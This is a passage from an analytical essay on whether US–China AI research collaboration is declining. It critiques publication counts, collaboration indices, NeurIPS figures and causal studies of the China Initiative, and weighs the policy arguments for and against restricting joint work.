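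Bifurcation could mean that the two countries wrote fewer papers together, that joint papers became a smaller share of their output, or that each formed more ties with a separate group of partners, which can happen even while the number of joint papers rises. The final phase also includes the years most affected by indexing lag. Zhang and colleagues' paper came out by March 2026, when many records for 2025 were probably still missing. A fall visible in 2022 and 2023 would be much better evidence than one that depends on data from 2025.

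*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* finds that the US and China have long diverged. Its data end in 2021, before the split that Zhang and colleagues describe began, so the two studies can't be describing the same event. Both could be right if the countries had been building separate networks for years and then began to write fewer papers together.

A third date, 2019, comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that tracks 74 technologies, including AI. The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* (2025) reports that joint US–China research in these technologies peaked that year. It also reports that the US share of China's international papers fell from nearly half in 2016 to just over a quarter by the end of the period. The peak is better evidence of a decline than the fall in share, because the share also depends on how many papers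 China writes with other countries. It would have fallen by almost as much if joint papers with the US had stayed level while China's international papers nearly doubled. AI may not have followed the same pattern as the other technologies, however.

### One conference, two headlines

Counting papers at a single conference avoids some of these problems, because the list of accepted papers is complete when it is published. In January 2026, WIRED published an analysis of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. It found 134 joint US–China papers out of 4,497 in 2024 and 141 out of 5,290 in 2025. The number of joint papers rose by 5%, but their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7% because the total number of papers grew by 18%. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* also gives a total of 5,290 papers for 2025 and reports that submissions rose by 38% to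 21,575.

Neither change is large enough to mean much. If a paper had the same chance of being a joint one in both years, a difference in share at least this big would turn up about a third of the time. The 2025 conference would have matched the 2024 share with 158 joint papers, only 17 more than WIRED found. The count rose by seven papers, but a count of this size can easily vary by a dozen from one year to the next by chance.

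Seventeen papers is also few enough for classification errors to matter. Microsoft, for example, has a research laboratory in Beijing, and a paper by researchers there and at Tsinghua University is domestic if classified by where they work. A program that assigns Microsoft to the US because of its headquarters would count it as a US–China paper. Missing real US–China papers seems at least as likely. According to KrASIA, the four most common affiliations at NeurIPS in 2025 were Tsinghua, Google, Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. With American and Chinese institutions this prominent, 2.7% looks low, given that joint papers made up 2.1% of all AI papers in the 2023 AI Index. If WIRED missed affiliations equally often in both years, both shares would be too low, but the comparison between them would still hold.

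The 2026 count of joint papers at NeurIPS will be harder to interpret. That year the conference appeared to ban Chinese interests, then reversed course four days later and apologised. Even so, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) will not count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 as achievements when it assesses scientists, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Some Chinese researchers may therefore submit their work elsewhere, including papers with American coauthors. The number of joint papers at NeurIPS would then fall even if the same people kept working together, and an analyst would have to check the other main conferences to tell whether collaboration had really declined.

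### Checking a headline about a rise or fall

1. Is it a count or a share? If it's a count, find out how much each country's total output grew over the same period.
2. If it's a share, what is the denominator?
3. Which corpus do the figures come from, and do both years come from the same release?
4. What is the last complete year? Remove anything later and see whether the rise or fall is still there.

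## How to test whether a decline means decoupling

A fall in joint US–China papers wouldn't by itself show that the two research systems are separating, even if it isn't a result of late records or a change of corpus. Researchers in the two countries might still write as many joint papers as the countries' size would predict. The fall might be caused by the growth of Chinese research rather than by politics. Researchers might also still read each other's work, move between the two countries and build on each other's software.

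### Are there fewer joint papers than expected?

The US government's statistics include an index of collaboration, which compares the number of joint papers with the number to expect. The National Science Board's *Publications Output* defines it as

index = (Cxy / Cx) / (Cy / Cw)

Cxy is the number of joint papers by countries X and Y, Cx and Cy are each country's total number of international papers, and Cw is the number of international papers in the whole database. The index is Y's share of X's international papers divided by Y's share of all international papers. Suppose X has 200 international papers, 40 of them with Y, and Y appears on 300 of the 1,000 in the database. The index is 20% divided by 30%, or 0.67. If Y were as common on X's international papers as it is on all international papers, the two would have written 60 papers together instead of 40.

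The US–China index across all fields rose from 0.84 in 2003 to 1.00 in 2022. The National Science Board also calculated the index for AI, treating 2003–22 as a single period, but gives no US–China value. It reports 13,631 joint US–China AI papers for that period, and each country had about 44,000 international AI papers. The index would therefore be above 1.00 only if the world produced more than about 142,000 international AI papers in those years.

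The Board treats 1.00 as the neutral value, but pairs with no preference for or against each other can score lower. Suppose ten countries each write ten papers with each of the other nine, and there are no other international papers. Every pair's index is then (10/90) / (90/450), or 0.56. The index is below 1.00 because a country can fill either of the two places on a two-country paper, but only one if its partner already fills the other. Papers with many countries raise the index.

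It is safer to compare the index across country pairs or years than to interpret a single value. In 2022 the American index with China was higher than with Germany (0.87) or the UK (0.84). The index with China had risen since 2003, but so had the index with the UK (by 0.15) and with Germany (by 0.19). The index also leaves out domestic papers, so it would hardly change if Chinese researchers cut back equally on work with every foreign partner.

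*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* uses a more elaborate baseline. It covers about 2 million AI papers in OpenAlex from 1990 to 2021. For each year it generates 500 random networks in which every country keeps, on average, its actual number of partner countries and its actual total of joint papers. The average over those networks is the expected number of joint papers for each pair. The study then expresses the gap as a z-score:

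z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

The number of joint US–China papers kept rising between 2000 and 2021, but it fell further below the expected number over time. The UK and Germany moved closer to the US and away from China. India, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Poland moved closer to China and away from the US. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both.

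A z-score can move further from zero simply because there are more papers. Suppose two countries always write 20% fewer joint papers than expected, and the standard deviation is the square root of the expected number, as it is for counts of independent random events. With 100 papers expected, the standard deviation is 10 and the z-score is −2. With 10,000 expected, the standard deviation is 100 and the z-score is −20. This looks like a large divergence, although the shortfall is still 20%.

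This particular problem doesn't affect the study's main results, because in its random networks the standard deviation for a pair like the US and China is about as large as the expected number of papers. A constant 20% shortfall therefore gives a z-score of about −0.2 whether the expected number is 100 or 10,000. If the z-score keeps falling, the percentage shortfall must be growing.

But the model has another bias, because it predicts a great many joint papers between the largest countries. A simplified version that fixes only each country's total shows the effect. Suppose two large countries have 20 joint papers each and ten small ones have 10 each. If they all spread their papers in proportion to their partners' totals, the two large countries write about 3.6 papers together, while the model predicts 4.9. If the large countries' totals double to 40, the figures become 13.5 and 22.6. The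 shortfall grows from about a quarter to two fifths, though no country has changed how it picks partners. China's rise produced a similar pair of large countries, so some of the measured divergence may come from the model.

The study's random networks preserve each country's total only on average, which inflates the standard deviation. The study includes a correction that removes the variation caused by swings in those totals. After the correction, the US–China gap remains and becomes more significant. However, the smaller standard deviation could bring back the effect of sheer numbers, and the correction doesn't show how the percentage shortfall changed.

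The US and China also diverge in a further check that shuffles partners while holding every country's total exactly fixed. But no country moves closer to both in that check, so the finding about countries that bridge the two is much less certain. The simplest remedy would be to publish the ratio of observed to expected papers for each year, using a baseline that matches partners in proportion to their totals.

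If the divergence is real, it began around 2000, so the recent restrictions can't have started it, though they may have added to it.

### Is politics the cause?

The main suspected cause is the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022. According to The Strategist, it mainly prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties on federal grant applications. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, began its own inquiries in 2018 and had investigated at least 214 scientists by July 2021.

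The best causal evidence comes from a study of the NIH investigations, *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024). It compares 35,140 US life scientists who had published with someone in China in 2010–14 with 78,086 who had foreign coauthors but none in China. The gap between the groups was stable until 2018. Afterwards, the scientists with Chinese ties published 2.1% fewer biomedical papers than expected from the comparison group, and citations to their papers were 10.1% lower. They published fewer papers with Chinese coauthors, and papers with other foreign coauthors did not make up the loss.

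The pandemic can't explain a change that began in 2019, but it could have made the change worse, since China's travel controls presumably hit people with Chinese partners hardest. Jia and colleagues found larger losses in fields that depended more on NIH money, which the investigations explain better than the pandemic does. In interviews, scientists also said they were reluctant to start new projects with Chinese institutions. It takes years for this reluctance to reduce the number of papers, so the long-run effect may be larger.

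This study is not about AI. The effect might be smaller in AI because many researchers work for companies and don't need federal grants, or larger because AI has military uses.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer because it covers science and engineering in general. The study matched 6,926 US scientists who had at least three papers with Chinese coauthors to 13,685 whose foreign coauthors were all from other countries. After 2019, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second. Scientists in the first group were also more likely to stop publishing, particularly in engineering and computing and in the mathematical and physical sciences. Politics could plausibly reduce joint papers in these ways, but the study measures funding and changes of topic, and doesn't estimate how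 many joint papers were lost.

China's own growth could also explain the decline. Using Scopus data, Wagner (2026) finds in *The Securitization of Science* that China's total output rose from about 604,000 papers in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025, while its purely domestic papers rose from 464,000 to 1.08 million. (Wagner calls the rise in total output 54%, but the counts imply 117%.) International papers therefore rose from about 140,000 to 230,000, but their share of China's output fell from 23% to 18%. The same pattern appears in AI.

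Wagner also argues that a fall driven by security policy should have been steepest in sensitive fields. But China's share fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points in fields such as computer science and engineering, compared with 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. This is decent evidence against a general retreat under political pressure, but much weaker evidence about the US, because the figures combine all of China's partners. If Chinese computer scientists replaced American coauthors with British or Singaporean ones, the share would stay the same. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* reports that joint US–China papers dropped by about 20% in recent years, especially in the most sensitive areas of engineering. Both findings can be true if researchers in those areas changed partners.

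For AI, the timing also points partly to growth at home, since China's international share peaked in 2015, three years before the China Initiative.

The Strategist argues that politics caused the decline. Joint US–China research on critical technologies peaked in 2019, just when any effect of the China Initiative would start to appear in published papers. The fall since then looks even steeper on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's measure of intensity, which divides joint research by √(R₁ × R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the two countries' total outputs. But that measure can fall because China's total output grows faster than its joint research with the US. If China's output quadruples while American output and joint research stay level, intensity halves.

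British figures in the same article suggest that government funding alone doesn't determine how much countries collaborate. The UK's national research funder spent £112 million on joint projects with China in 2016 and £400,000 in 2022, yet collaboration between the two countries levelled off instead of collapsing. Some of the joint papers may have come from older grants, so collaboration could still fall.

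The effects of visa restrictions are harder to detect. A doctoral student who couldn't enter the US in 2020 would probably have written most of their joint papers several years later, so the loss of papers would appear gradually and overlap with the effects of the pandemic.

Some recent rules affect AI directly. In March 2026, NeurIPS briefly banned papers from researchers at institutions under US sanctions, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reports that the ban would have covered companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. In its *Statement* (2026), the China Association for Science and Technology refused to count the conference's papers, ended funding for scholars to attend, and redirected the money to Chinese conferences and to foreign ones that "respect the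 rights and interests of Chinese scholars". Neither rule was a general ban on Americans and Chinese writing papers together, but both gave them a reason to avoid NeurIPS.

A convincing test for AI would follow the design of Jia and colleagues. It would match American AI researchers who had Chinese coauthors before 2018 with similar researchers who had coauthors in countries such as Canada or Germany, then compare how many partnerships in each group survived. China's growth would still complicate the comparison, because it gives Chinese researchers more partners at home regardless of US policy.

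### Are other links shrinking too?

Researchers can stop writing papers together and still rely on each other's results. Citations are the easiest way to check whether they do. In AI, *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* finds that citations between the US and China rose but fell further below the number expected from random networks, as joint papers did. It uses the same kind of random networks for both, so the same doubts apply to the citation result.

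Across all fields of science, American authors cited Chinese papers published in 2020 about half as often as China's output would predict (an index of 0.48), according to the National Science Board. The index for British papers was 1.37. China's low index shows distance between the two research systems, but a single year can't show whether that distance is growing.

Shared software leaves even less trace in publication records. A researcher in Boston who adapts an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba depends on Chinese work without having a Chinese coauthor. Model-sharing sites often record which model a new one was built from, so an analyst could count how often American and Chinese developers build on each other's models. The National Science Board (2026) has mapped which countries' programmers collaborate on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, but only for 2024.

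Migration affects joint papers more than any of these factors, because people who move keep working with their old coauthors. In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024) tracked about 363,000 AI scientists from 2000 to 2021. Scientists who had moved from China to the US had China-based coauthors on 42% of their later papers, compared with 1.5% for similar US-based scientists who hadn't moved. For scientists who had moved from the US to China, the corresponding figures were 54% and 2.8%.

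These ties also last. Ten years after moving to China, scientists still had US-based coauthors on about 36% of their papers, down from 57% at first. Among scientists who moved to the US, the share of papers with China-based coauthors rose from 45% to 51%.

Joint papers are a slow indicator of decoupling because people who had already moved would keep producing them for years after migration stopped. Worse relations could even increase the count for a while. Jia and colleagues found suggestive evidence that life scientists with Chinese ties became more likely to leave the US after 2018, and any who went to China probably kept writing with former American colleagues.

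Kitajima and Okamura (2023), in *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration*, measured the distance between two countries' research across all fields by the share of their combined papers that they wrote jointly. They also tracked year-to-year changes in researchers' affiliations. On both measures, the US and China converged rapidly and then began to diverge. A decline in both is better evidence of decoupling than a decline in one, although the measure based on papers would also show a growing distance if China only wrote more papers at home.

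Company research may be the largest gap in publication data. According to the National Science Board's *Knowledge and Technology Transfer*, the number of US papers across all fields with an author from business fell from over 58,000 in 2008 to just over 51,000 in 2023. When a company stops publishing, its joint work with Chinese researchers drops out of the count even if that work continues. Conversely, two companies that never published together could end a long partnership without affecting any publication statistics.

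### What would be lost if joint work stopped?

US–China AI papers receive more citations than similar papers involving only one of the two countries. AlShebli and colleagues assigned each paper to its last author's country, since the last author usually runs the laboratory, and counted citations over two years. They compared papers from the same year with the same number of authors and the same last-author institution. Chinese-led papers with American coauthors were cited more throughout 2000–21. American-led papers with Chinese coauthors were cited more only in the later years, most clearly in the last five. The advantage was larger in AI than in seven other areas of computer science, and researchers citing their compatriots didn't fully explain it.

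Stronger authors may be more likely to have foreign coauthors, which could explain some, perhaps most, of this advantage. The main comparison doesn't control for how good the other coauthors are, and a Chinese researcher who gets to work with an American laboratory is probably better than average. AlShebli and colleagues addressed part of the problem by comparing papers with the same last author, and the advantage remained. But the head of a laboratory may still bring in foreign partners for the most promising projects. It would help to compare papers by the same coauthors with and without the foreign partner, or to look at partnerships that ended for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, such as a change in visa rules.

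There can be a case for restricting joint work even when it is productive. The Strategist argues that democracies need to guard against China's exploitation of their research, and points to a 2018 report on Australian universities that worked with the Chinese military, often through universities that seemed to be civilian. Publishing the results doesn't remove this concern, because a coauthor learns more than a reader does, including which approaches failed, how to run the experiments and whom to hire. Highly cited collaborations may be the ones that transfer the most useful knowledge.

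Critics reply that the restrictions have done a lot of harm and uncovered little wrongdoing. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022) wrote as editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals that investigators had found very little evidence of stolen trade secrets. The Quincy Institute considers it outdated to assume that China gets ahead by copying, since China now leads in much of science. In a separate brief, it warns that the US would know less about frontier research if China became the centre of global collaboration. It recommends precise safeguards around sensitive work instead of broad barriers.

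That compromise is harder to apply in AI than in most fields, because the same advance in computer vision can improve a medical scanner or a targeting system. Much of the disagreement is about whether officials can identify the dangerous projects in advance. If they can, narrow rules would protect most of the benefits of joint research. Otherwise, governments must either accept that some sensitive research will leak or give up a good deal of harmless work.
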